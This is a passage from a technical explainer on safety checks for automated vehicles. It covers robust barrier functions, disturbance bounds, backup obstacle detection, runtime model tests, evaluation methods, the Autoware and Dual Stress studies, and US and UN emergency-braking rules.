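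van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, apply the idea to the fallback manoeuvre. Their filter predicts the machine's path under the backup controller and surrounds it with a tube that widens with time, so that the tube contains every path the disturbance could cause. The filter then keeps the whole tube safe instead of only the predicted path. If the example car's braking may fall short by 3 m/s², the prediction has the car at rest 3.5 seconds after the brakes act. The slowest-braking car in the tube is then still moving at 10.6 m/s and is 18.7 m further on, so the prediction has to run for about 7 seconds, until that car has stopped too. The team tested the method in simulation on a rotating spacecraft and on a point that accelerates along a line, which is the same model as the two-number car.

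*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) makes the bolder claim that its method keeps a set invariant under any bounded disturbance, without prior information about the disturbance. The method adds a term to the barrier condition that grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the term outweighs the disturbance before the machine reaches the edge of the set.

But the theorem assumes a valid barrier function, which means that some available command always meets the condition. Suppose the designer uses b = 4 m/s² in h and the brakes can reach at most 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, full braking then raises h at 10 m per second, and a disturbance that lowers it faster than that pushes the car out of the set. For a car, the designer therefore still needs a bound on the disturbance, but uses it to choose the brakes instead of putting it in the formula.

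### Input-to-state safety

Input-to-state safety accepts that the car may leave the original set and limits how far, whereas the methods so far try to keep that set invariant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gave conditions under which a relaxed version of the set stays invariant despite disturbances. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) formalized this by defining a set as input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant and gets closer to the original as the disturbance gets smaller.

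Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, show how a designer can control the size of that larger set. The machine receives the command plus an unknown error, which is never larger than δ. The filter enforces a stricter barrier condition:

h′ ≥ −k × h + g²/ε

Here k is the decay rate, g measures how strongly the command affects h (v/b for the car) and ε is a number the designer chooses. If the filter always meets this condition, h never falls below

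−ε × δ²/(4k)

For the example car, the extra term makes the filter brake harder than the ordinary barrier function would, by v/(bε). With k = 1 per second and ε = 4 s³/m, the difference is 0.83 m/s² at 20 m/s. The worst violation then depends on how far the actual braking can fall short of the commanded braking.

| Largest braking error | Lowest value of h | Fastest possible impact |
|---|---|---|
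| 1 m/s² | −1 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | −4 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | −9 m | 10.4 m/s |

Doubling the error quadruples the violation. Setting ε to 1 cuts every violation to a quarter, but the filter then brakes 3.3 m/s² harder at 20 m/s, so it intervenes much earlier. A designer who knows δ can calculate the violation in advance and add it to the required gap, so that the car stops before it reaches the crate.

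The theorem does not limit the braking command, so it holds for the car only if the brakes have spare capacity. At the edge of the set, with ε = 4, the filter commands a deceleration of 6.83 m/s². The designer must therefore set b in h below the deceleration the brakes can deliver.

Alan and colleagues also let ε vary with h, so that the extra caution is strong near the edge of the safe set and weak further inside. In their simulation, a motor holds a pendulum upright while an unplanned torque pushes it. With an ordinary barrier function, the pendulum swung well outside the safe set. With the extra term, it stayed inside whether ε was constant or varied. Both versions had the same guarantee, but the one with a varying ε let the pendulum come closer to the edge and so interfered less.

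They then tried the method on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer, which received data by radio from the vehicle ahead. Their model assumed that the computer sets the rear-axle torque directly. The real braking system did not behave that way, and a controller that had kept the safe distance in simulation violated it on the road. They measured the mismatch and used it to set the extra term, and the truck then kept the safe distance in both simulation and the experiment.

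This is the best evidence here that such a remedy works on a real vehicle. The remedy needs a bound, which in this case came from measurements on that truck. Those measurements give little information about the same truck with a loaded trailer or hot brakes. Alan and colleagues call finding the bound an important step in the design.

### Estimating the disturbance on the move

A bound that covers the worst conditions everywhere makes the vehicle too cautious where conditions are good. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called space2time that adjusts the bound during the journey. The paper's example is a drone among tall buildings, where the wind strengthens as the drone descends. If the filter assumes the strongest wind everywhere, the drone hardly leaves the open sky. If it measures the wind and assumes it will stay the same, the drone descends into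 stronger wind with too little room to recover.

The method works in two stages. Before the flight, the computer solves the reachability game for winds that grow steadily stronger over time, with a separate solution for each rate of growth. During the flight:

1. The drone estimates how strong the wind is now and how fast it has been changing.
2. The filter takes the fastest recent change and calculates how soon the wind would reach its known maximum at that rate.
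3. It looks up the stored solution for that rate and time, and changes the controller's command as little as possible to keep the drone safe.

The drone also needs somewhere to retreat where it can withstand the strongest wind, such as the sky above the roofs. Tonkens and colleagues describe the filter as realistic about the present and pessimistic about the future.

The same reasoning would work for a car on a road that is getting slippery. Suppose the example car's brakes take effect at 21.2 m/s, when the road allows braking at 6 m/s², but that limit is falling by 0.5 m/s² every second and could drop as low as 3 m/s². The check allows 37.5 m for braking if it uses the current limit throughout, 74.9 m if it uses the lowest limit from the start, and 42.3 m if it uses a limit that keeps falling at the same rate.

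In simulation, Tonkens and colleagues flew 50 randomised routes with each filter and counted the share in which the drone broke a safety limit.

| Filter | Routes with a violation | Average closest distance to each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the measured wind stays the same | 96% | 1.09 |
| Assumes the strongest wind everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| space2time, solved on a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| space2time, solved by a neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

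The version solved on a grid was nearly as safe as the worst-case filter and came much closer to the goals. The neural-network version had far more violations, mainly because it approximated the solution badly. Many of these violations happened where there was no wind. A real drone has too many state variables for a grid, so the hardware test had to use a network.

In that test, small drones flew among stacked boxes. The space2time filter completed all five trials without a crash, while a filter that assumed unchanging wind crashed in four of five. The team simulated the wind by adding an artificial disturbance to the drones' position readings. Five successes are also weak evidence, because a filter that fails on 34% of routes would complete five in a row about one time in eight.

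The method requires a known maximum for the disturbance, a known limit on how quickly it changes from place to place, and an accurate model of everything else. It is also harder to apply to a car than to a drone. Wind pushes on a drone all the time, so the drone can measure it, but a car can measure the road's maximum grip only when its tyres come close to the limit. Slowing gently at 1 m/s² shows that the road allows at least 1 m/s², but not whether it would allow 3 or 6.

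### Learning a bound from data

Engineers can also estimate the bound from recorded data. Tonkens and colleagues mention two earlier methods that collect measurements as the machine operates and update the disturbance expected at each place. Both methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty, which is large where measurements are scarce. The computer then solves the reachability game again with the new bounds, which is possible only for systems with few state variables. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) pursues the same aim for barrier functions, whose standard form does not account for uncertainty in the system.

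Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces a bound without any model of how the errors arise. Suppose a manufacturer records the deceleration in 999 emergency stops and ranks them from weakest to strongest. The next stop is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the enlarged ranking, so the probability that it will be weaker than the tenth-weakest recorded stop is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The designer can use that recorded value as b and report the 1% bound.

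The guarantee holds only if the next stop comes from the same mixture of conditions as the recorded ones, so stops recorded in summer don't give a valid bound for winter. The 1% failure rate is also an average over the whole mixture. If ten of the 999 stops happened on ice and were the ten weakest, the bound would fail on nearly every icy road and almost never anywhere else.

The sample also has to be large. Getting the failure rate down to one in a million would take 999,999 recorded stops, with the weakest one as the bound. Perception errors are easier to record in such numbers, but the check uses a new reading ten times a second, so a bound on the gap error that fails for 1% of readings would fail about once every ten seconds. The induction over checks needs the bound to hold every time.

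### A separate detector for missed obstacles

A bound on the gap error doesn't help when the software doesn't detect the obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looked at four fatal crashes with published investigations, including the one in Tempe. In the other three, the car had not detected a lorry or a crash barrier in its path.

One design keeps the ordinary driving software, with its neural networks, and adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector, a conventional LiDAR algorithm. The algorithm compares the heights and distances of neighbouring laser points and treats them as an obstacle where the surface rises steeply enough. It doesn't identify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is. If the safety layer detects an obstacle on a possible collision course that the driving software has missed, the car brakes.

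Because the algorithm is simple geometry, the team could prove how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. From that they derive a highest safe speed:

v = √((b × L)² + 2b × D) − b × L

where D is the distance at which the detector reliably finds the obstacle, less a small margin, and L is the longest computing delay. With braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m high (the back of a saloon car), the result is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. Working backwards, D is only about 21 m, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m in clear air.

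The 0.01-second delay matches the longest time the team measured for comparing the obstacles and deciding to brake. It excludes any wait for the sensor, the build-up of brake force, and detection, which took up to 0.038 seconds. With the example car's 6 m/s² braking, its 0.60-second reaction budget and an accelerating controller, a detection distance of 21 m supports only 11.6 m/s (42 km/h), so a car that relied on this detector could not drive at 20 m/s.

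The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found these too, because in 153 cases the human label was larger than the object and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. Many of the 7,565 are repeated sightings of the same vehicles, so the test covers fewer distinct objects.

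They also ran simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle that they had deleted from the driving software's output. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, the car with the deleted obstacle collided more often.

The guarantee covers only solid obstacles that reflect laser light and are stationary or moving away. By the team's rule of thumb, the LiDAR's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, which would cut the safe speed to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s. Braking systems are known to perform poorly in night tests, but darkness affects a LiDAR less than a camera because a LiDAR supplies its own light. The safety layer also stops intervening once the driving software detects the obstacle, even if the car then drives into it. The permission check covers this case if it calculates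 time-to-harm from obstacles found by the separate detector as well as those found by the driving software.

### Brakes that are about to fail

The assumed braking rate can also suddenly become wrong. Cars contain protection devices that shut down a system before it damages itself or becomes dangerous, and a shutdown can disable the brakes or steering. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as a battery monitor that disconnects an electric car's drive when a cell overheats, and a device that cuts power if the motor drives forward while the brakes are on hard for more than half a second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not account for such shutdowns because it assumes fixed limits on braking and acceleration.

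Hoffmann and colleagues predict how long the brakes will remain available, either from a table that engineers prepare or from a model that extrapolates readings such as temperature. If the car can't stop within that time at its normal braking rate, it brakes harder, with a deceleration equal to its speed divided by the time left. The car must do this even on an empty road, because any obstacle it meets after losing its brakes is a danger.

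Stopping the example car from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds, plus the reaction time. With only one second of warning, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², which is impossible. It needs more than four seconds of warning to be certain of stopping.

In a simulation in the CARLA driving simulator, an electric car developed a battery fault that led to a shutdown one second later. A car with fixed limits began to overtake and lost control outside its lane, while a car with a prediction of the shutdown braked and stopped in its lane beforehand. In another simulation, the fault occurred during overtaking, with oncoming traffic. The car had been accelerating from 10 m/s when the one-second warning came, so stopping in time would have required braking at more than 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. The idea is sound, but the predictor has to look much further ahead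 than one second to be useful at ordinary speeds. The same work also extends the induction of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to cover the shutdowns, provided the prediction arrives in time and other drivers obey the rules.

### Testing the model while driving

The car can test whether it is still moving as the model predicts, instead of bounding the error in advance. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such tests from models that engineers have verified with a theorem prover. Each test is a formula that compares two successive measurements and is true only if the model allows the car to get from the first to the second. The prover also verifies the derivation, so a programming mistake can't make the test differ from the model. When the formula is false, the model's proof no longer covers the car, and the fallback takes over.

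Under the model, the example car's speed must fall by at least 0.6 m/s every 0.10 seconds during full braking. On a road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, it falls by 0.3 m/s in that time. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.1 m/s, two readings 0.10 seconds apart may not be enough to distinguish the two cases, but two readings 0.20 seconds apart always are.

By then the car is 33.3 m from the crate, moving at 20.6 m/s, and needs 70.7 m to stop. The test correctly finds the fault, but the car still hits the crate at 15.0 m/s because its only fallback is the braking it is already doing. The car could have stopped on that road only if the check had refused permission at least 87.3 m from the crate, but at that distance the car had no reason to brake hard and so had no measurement of the grip.

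This kind of test helps with errors that show up early. During ordinary driving, the car can detect a heavy load or worn brake pads long before an emergency by comparing the braking it gets with the brake pressure it applies. The check can then use a lower b for the rest of the journey. The test can also catch a motor that accelerates harder than 2 m/s² while the car still has room to stop. A mismatch matters less if the car finds it while still in the stoppable set for the true values. After that, finding it can only make the crash less severe.

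### Where the bound has to come from

Every remedy so far relies on a proof that the car is safe if the error stays within some limit. The proof can't establish that the error does stay within that limit.

More sensors and better algorithms reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A car on dry asphalt 100 m before a patch of black ice that its sensors can't detect gets the same readings as it would on a road without the ice, so any on-board method must treat the two cases alike. It either slows the car on both roads or risks a crash on the icy one. The knowledge needed to tell the roads apart has to come from elsewhere, such as a weather service, a report from a car ahead or a rule that the car doesn't drive in frost.

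The other numbers also rest on claims about engineering, maintenance and law, which an investigator can examine but which don't follow from the mathematics of the check. A manufacturer can learn how weak the brakes can get by testing cars with worn pads and a full load. It can keep them from getting weaker than that by fitting a second brake circuit or designing the car not to start when a service is overdue. Regulators can help by setting standards. Perception Simplex, for example, assumes a safety standard that sets the minimum height of an obstacle the car must detect, and its guarantee applies only to obstacles at least that tall.

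### How large an error a crash would need

Since nobody can prove the bound, it helps to know how wrong it would have to be before the car crashes. *Quantifying Trajectory Safety by the Minimum Data Corruption Needed to Crash* calls this approach crash safety. Its example is a car that would crash if somebody turned its steering wheel by as much as 3 degrees during the journey. Distance alone can be a misleading measure of safety, because a car may pass close to an obstacle and still need a large disturbance to hit it.

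The idea can also be applied to a system that engineers know only from noisy measurements. The computer considers every model that would fit the data if the measurements were wrong by up to a certain amount, and finds the smallest amount at which one of those models leads to a crash. In one example, the system's state is two numbers, and the data are 40 measurements of how it moves, each wrong by up to 0.5. A model that leads to a crash fits the data only if the errors can reach 0.5499, so the system is safe, but by a margin of only 0.0499.

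The calculation approaches the answer from below, so stopping early is safe but may be inconclusive. The first three rounds gave 0.0582, 0.4423 and 0.4864, all under 0.5, and only the fourth certified the system. The calculation is too slow to run while a vehicle is moving, and Miller and Sznaier list faster versions as future work. They also note that the true size of the measurement error may be unknown, in which case there is nothing to compare 0.5499 with.

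The stopping formula is enough to answer the same question for the example car. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 60 m from the crate, the check denies permission now, and the controller accelerates until the brakes act.

| Quantity | The check assumes | A crash needs |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 6 m/s² | less than 4.7 m/s² |
| Reaction time | 0.60 s | more than 0.95 s |
| Gap | 60 m | less than 49.8 m |

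The middle row is time-to-harm, the crash-safety measure for an error in the reaction time. Each row assumes the other numbers are right, but smaller errors can add up. Braking of 5.3 m/s² or a reaction time of 0.80 seconds would do no harm alone, but together they would make the car hit the crate.

The designer can use the thresholds to decide which assumption needs the most evidence. Brake hardware that stops the car when permission expires already keeps missed checks from pushing the reaction time above 0.95 seconds. Worn tyres on a wet road may be enough to reduce braking below 4.7 m/s², so measurements of braking in poor conditions are more useful for this car than a faster computer.

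## Testing the check and judging the evidence

An evaluator who has to approve a finished check starts with a proof, a list of assumptions and a car. Ordinary driving barely tests the assumptions, because a good driving controller rarely comes near the limits, so the evaluator has to create bad conditions on purpose.

### Auditing the assumptions

For each assumption in the proof, the manufacturer should supply the bound, the measurements behind it and the name of the person who must act if the assumption stops being true. For the example car's guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the measurements should be records of stops on wet roads with worn tyres and a full load. An assumption fails the audit if nobody measured it, or if the measurements come from milder conditions than the car will meet. It also fails if two departments interpret the same number differently. For example, if the brake engineers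 give 0.25 seconds as the time to reach half force and the check's designer takes it as the time to reach full force, every permission lasts too long.

The evaluator can test some of the proof's assumptions directly. The proof assumes that the driving controller can reach the motor only through the permission check, so the evaluator withdraws permission and has the controller request full acceleration. If the car speeds up, the proof does not apply to it. The evaluator also has to drive the car on an ordinary route, because a check that never lets the car move would pass most other tests.

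### Timing the reaction under load

Software logs don't include the wait for the sensor or the build-up of brake force, so the evaluator measures reaction time from outside the software. The evaluator records when a soft target springs into the lane, and an accelerometer in the car records when the deceleration reaches 6 m/s². The time between the two must never exceed the reaction budget, which is 0.60 seconds in the example. The test should run with the computer as busy as it will ever be, with a crowded scene, a hot processor and background jobs running.

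The test result also depends on when the target appears, which can be at any point in the LiDAR's 0.10-second scan. The scan data can then reach the check at any point in the check's own 0.10-second cycle. If both timings are random, the waits for the scan and the check are both in the longest tenth of their range in only one trial in a hundred. The evaluator should therefore release the target at 0.01-second steps through the cycle.

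One reaction of 0.62 seconds fails the test, even if the other 299 average 0.45 seconds. But 300 trials within the limit don't prove the reaction-time budget, because if 1% of reactions exceeded the limit, all 300 would still pass about one time in twenty. To support the budget, the manufacturer needs the calculated maximum reaction time and brake hardware that acts when permission expires.

### Searching for the worst case in simulation

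Random simulated driving rarely produces the worst case. A search program can look for it by varying the crate's position, the timing of the readings and the controller's commands, keeping the variations that leave the least spare distance, and varying those again. Any crash within the stated bounds means there is an error in the check, the proof or the simulation. A crash that happens only when braking is as weak as 4 m/s², outside those bounds, helps show how much margin the car has but is not evidence of an error in the check.

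A search may find no crashes because the car is safe or because the search is weak, so the evaluator has to test the search too. In the example car's known worst case, it gets permission at 49.8 m, accelerates for 0.60 seconds, and stops exactly at the crate. A search that never gets the car closer than 2 m has missed this case. The evaluator can also plant a fault, such as the weaker rule that ignores the reaction time, and see whether the search finds the resulting crash at 11.7 m/s.

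### Braking on poor surfaces

The car then has to brake on a real, wet track, with worn tyres and a full load, on the steepest descent it may use. From 20 m/s, it should stop within 33.3 m of the point where the brakes reach full force. A car that takes 36 m is braking at only 5.6 m/s². If it started from the smallest gap the check permits, and the controller accelerated until the brakes acted, it would hit the crate at 5.8 m/s. Repeated stops heat the brakes, so the tenth stop should meet the same limit as the first.

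### Injecting delays and sensor faults

The evaluator next breaks parts of the system while the car is moving.

| Fault | What the car should do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to the check's computer | Start braking within 0.35 s of the last valid reading | It carries on with the last command |
| Freeze the gap at 60 m but keep renewing the time stamp | Refuse, because the gap isn't shrinking | It drives into the crate at 20 m/s |
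| Delay every reading by 0.30 s | Refuse, because the readings are more than 0.20 s old | It brakes 6 m late and hits the crate at up to 8.5 m/s |
| Delete the crate from the driving software's list of objects | Brake when the separate detector finds it | It reaches the crate without braking |
| Restart the check during an emergency stop | Keep braking until a new permission arrives | It releases the brakes during the restart |

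The evaluator should repeat the delay test with the sensor's clock set 0.30 seconds ahead. This makes old readings look fresh, and only a separate test of the clocks can find the fault.

### Late and needless interventions

An intervention is late if the car is already outside the stoppable set when full braking begins. A needless intervention is harder to define, because a refusal can be right even if no collision would have followed. The evaluator can replay the scene with correct sensor readings. If the check refuses again, the refusal follows from the designer's bounds and is a drawback of them. If it permits the action, a bad reading or a software error caused the braking.

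The results should report both kinds of needless intervention alongside late interventions, because a check could avoid all needless interventions by never braking, or all late ones by never letting the car move.

To judge whether an alarm came in time, the evaluator needs a deadline that doesn't depend on the check under test, such as the last-feasible-brake deadline, after which full braking no longer avoids contact. *Dual Stress* counts an alarm as actionable if it gives 0.1 seconds of notice, but the example car needs up to 0.30 seconds to turn an alarm into full braking. At 20 m/s, an alarm 0.1 seconds before the deadline could therefore still end in an impact at 6.9 m/s.

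### The Dual Stress experiment

The August 2026 study tested whether a driving controller's own calculations could supply a useful alarm. The controller replans 20 times a second and looks 1.1 seconds ahead. Each plan is meant to satisfy barrier conditions that keep the car away from other vehicles, but the controller may violate them at a large penalty. For each condition, the calculation also yields a multiplier, which measures how much the plan would improve if the condition were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero when an obstacle doesn't restrict the car and large when the car has trouble avoiding it. The alarm goes off when the weighted sum of the multipliers, called dual stress, rises far enough above its starting level.

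They compared this alarm with 15 conventional detectors based on predicted distance, time to collision and required braking. They tuned every threshold on 500 training scenarios to catch as many collisions as possible while raising false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless scenarios. They fixed the thresholds and the pass mark before running 2,000 new scenarios. In each one, a simulated one-tenth-scale car met six others in crossing traffic at a nominal 3 m/s.

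The car collided in 316 scenarios, and in 309 of these braking could still have prevented the collision after the first time step.

| Source of an actionable alarm | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 128 |
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| The 15 detectors only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

The researchers then re-ran the 85 scenarios in which only dual stress had warned in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, or 96.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.1% to 98.8%. This is stronger evidence than a calculated deadline, because the simulation included the car's actual response to the brakes. But the researchers have not yet run a control in which the car brakes just as hard at times without an alarm. Braking at any time delays the car's arrival at the crossing point, which might prevent many of the same collisions. The result supports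 braking at the alarm, but it doesn't establish that this works better than braking at a random time.

The 78 collisions without a timely alarm matter more for a permission check. An alarm sounded in all 78, but the first one typically came 0.05 seconds after the deadline. Together the two methods gave a timely alarm in 75% of the 309 collisions. That would be useful in a warning system, but a check that guarantees safety has to do so in every collision. Hard braking in up to a tenth of harmless encounters would also be intolerable on a road.

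The researchers repeated the 2,000 scenarios under eleven changed conditions, without retuning anything. The table gives some of the results.

| Change | Collisions that braking could have prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 309 |
| Readings 0.05 s late | 578 |
| Readings 0.10 s late | 969 |
| 5% of readings lost | 334 |
| Tyre grip reduced by a quarter | 402 |
| Drive and brake torque reduced by a fifth | 346 |

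A delay of a tenth of a second tripled the number of collisions, while losing a quarter of the grip increased collisions by less than a third. At 3 m/s, the car travels 0.3 m in a tenth of a second, half the 0.6 m distance it is meant to keep, and the controller's model does not include this delay. The proportions would differ for a full-size car, but the result supports testing a system with added delays even after it has passed its braking tests.

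In a scripted intersection scene, the alarm also stopped giving any warning once the crossing vehicle exceeded about 2 m/s, because the multipliers need roughly a second to build up. The conventional detectors still gave about 4 seconds of warning. All the traffic moved at constant speed, which makes prediction easy, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a physical car.

### The assessment of Autoware

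In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a complete driving system, Autoware.Universe, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Autoware.Universe is the latest version of the open-source system Autoware. The team generated 783 test cases covering 14 driving skills. For most skills, they graded the cases by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve, and left out the trivial and the physically impossible ones. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant the system failed that skill. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skills.

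One skill was driving straight through an intersection at 5 m/s while an oncoming car turns left across the path. Of 297 runs, 165 ended in a collision. In 102 of these, the automated car was still 9.3 to 19.3 m from the area where the paths cross when the other car began to turn. Steady braking at 1.4 m/s² from that moment would have stopped it in time in every case. But it never braked in 23 runs, and in the other 79 it began braking after a median of 2.3 seconds, having covered about 11.5 m. By then it could no longer stop in time. The median deceleration required in the 102 runs was 10.7 m/s², more than the 7.06 m/s² that the team assumes a dry road allows. In the 79 late-braking runs, the car achieved a median of 0.40 m/s².

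At 5 m/s, the example car's check would refuse permission 6.6 m from the crossing area. That is early enough to prevent all 102 collisions, but only if the check treats the area as blocked as soon as the other car begins to turn. The check would therefore need a prediction of the other car's movement as well as a gap and a speed. Better sensors would not have helped Autoware.Universe, because the team gave it the exact position of every road user.

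In the other 63 collisions, the automated car was between 1.3 m short of the crossing area and 0.8 m past its edge when the other car began to turn. The automated car was already braking, but stopping from 5 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 2.1 m, so braking could not help. It might have cleared the area if it had kept going. In six runs at a roundabout, Autoware.Universe passed in front of a merging car and then braked almost to a standstill, and the other car hit it from behind. Evaluators will miss such faults if braking is the right response in every test scene.

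Small changes to a scene also affected the collision rate. At 5 m/s, the system had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it collided in 78 of 99 runs at the same speed when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

A car's average deceleration can look adequate even if it brakes late. In 36 collisions during right turns, the average was close to what the car needed, but typically 61% of the slowing happened in the last second before contact. An evaluator should therefore record the braking force throughout the approach.

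The same system was far too cautious elsewhere. It followed other cars 5.5 to 9.4 seconds behind, while the team counts 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. In 98 of 108 runs in which a car cut in front, its time-to-collision fell into the most cautious category. In a single overall score, this excess caution would offset the late braking.

These collision rates don't predict the rate on real roads, because the team picked difficult cases. To estimate the real-road rate, they ran a separate test of about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, where other drivers made dangerous moves more often than real people do. To correct for this, they gave each crash less weight the more they had exaggerated the behaviour behind it. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The team concedes that Autoware.Universe may not match commercial systems.

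The track tests also used two real cars. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual vehicles and crashed in various ways, as the simulation had predicted.

### The US braking standard and its proposed delay

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, comes close to a test for permission checks, though US law prescribes no test specifically for them. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024. According to the National Law Review, new cars and light trucks must avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

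To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at 62 mph, the example car, with its brakes and 0.60-second reaction budget, has to respond 81 m away, or 2.9 seconds before contact. An attentive driver might still be planning to change lanes at that distance. If the system waits for the driver to act, it may hit the vehicle, but responding at 81 m means it will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

The standard gives large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this deadline to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models the systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but gives no pass rates. NHTSA is inviting comments for 60 days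 after publication, including data on false braking.

The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule extending it. The headline of the agency's announcement suggests the extension is already final, and Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, and FenderBender both reported it that way. CollisionWeek correctly called it a proposal.

Manufacturers have opposed the standard since it appeared. In 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus petitioned the agency over it (NHTSA, 2025). The agency made minor changes that November and denied the other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision disastrous and argued that the rule would frustrate drivers and make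 cars more expensive without really improving safety. The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. The agency now shares part of the industry's concern. In a notice quoted by Land Line, it warns that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles, which would bar those vehicles from sale.

Safety groups object to the delay. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls it unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She argues that manufacturers already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying the braking rule while speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

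Neither the 90% figure nor the tests of 2025 models establish whether manufacturers can meet the 2029 date. The 90% figure includes systems that could not pass the no-contact test, and the 2025 models went on sale about five years before the deadline.

### The UN regulations

Many countries outside the United States follow United Nations vehicle regulations. When Regulation 152, on emergency braking for cars and vans, came into force in 2020, it required the system to command at least 5 m/s² of braking. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h had to avoid it, but a car approaching at 60 km/h was allowed to hit it at up to 35 km/h. A permission check that allowed such an impact would have failed at its purpose, even though the regulation permitted the impact. Later amendments extended the regulation to cyclists.

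Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is closer to a permission check because the system does the driving. It came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. For a slower car that cuts in, the 2021 text requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

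where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The first term is the v/(2b) that a check must add when it counts time to contact, with b at 6 m/s². The 0.35 seconds is an allowance for the reaction. At a speed difference of 20 m/s, the limit is 2.02 seconds, or 40.3 m. If the example car needed its full 0.60 seconds from that moment, it would hit the other car at a closing speed of 7.7 m/s. The regulation gives it some help, because the rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A check can use that time to detect the cut-in and prepare to brake.

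### Crash reductions and false activations

Automatic braking prevents many crashes. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that cars with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without them. In a later study, she found about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night, which fits the weakness in NHTSA's own tests. NHTSA forecasts that Standard 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. For scale, US motor vehicle crashes killed 39,254 people in 2024, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety.

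The evidence on false activations is weaker. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle on the road. Some stopped completely in a live lane. The investigation is still active, according to Land Line, and other lorry drivers have told regulators about braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. These reports establish that false activations happen and can be dangerous, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many went unreported or how far the lorries drove. Two months after opening the investigation, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration proposed to require automatic braking on heavy vehicles, in *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023).

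Even at a low rate of false braking, false stops can outnumber real emergencies, which are rare. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles. A system that brakes falsely once every 33,000 miles would make about ten false stops over that distance.

### Crash records and proofs

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars with the example check drives 50 million km a year, and the check has to trigger an emergency stop once every 500,000 km. That makes 100 emergency stops a year. If the brakes are too weak in one of every thousand stops, the fleet will average one crash from weak brakes every ten years. The guarantee would be false from the first day, but the fleet would probably go years without such a crash.

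A clean record may also be due to the driving controller rather than the check. With a good controller, the check seldom has to act, and a check with a disconnected brake cable would have the same record until the first emergency. To learn about the check from road data, an evaluator has to count how often it refused permission and find out how much room the car had left when it stopped.

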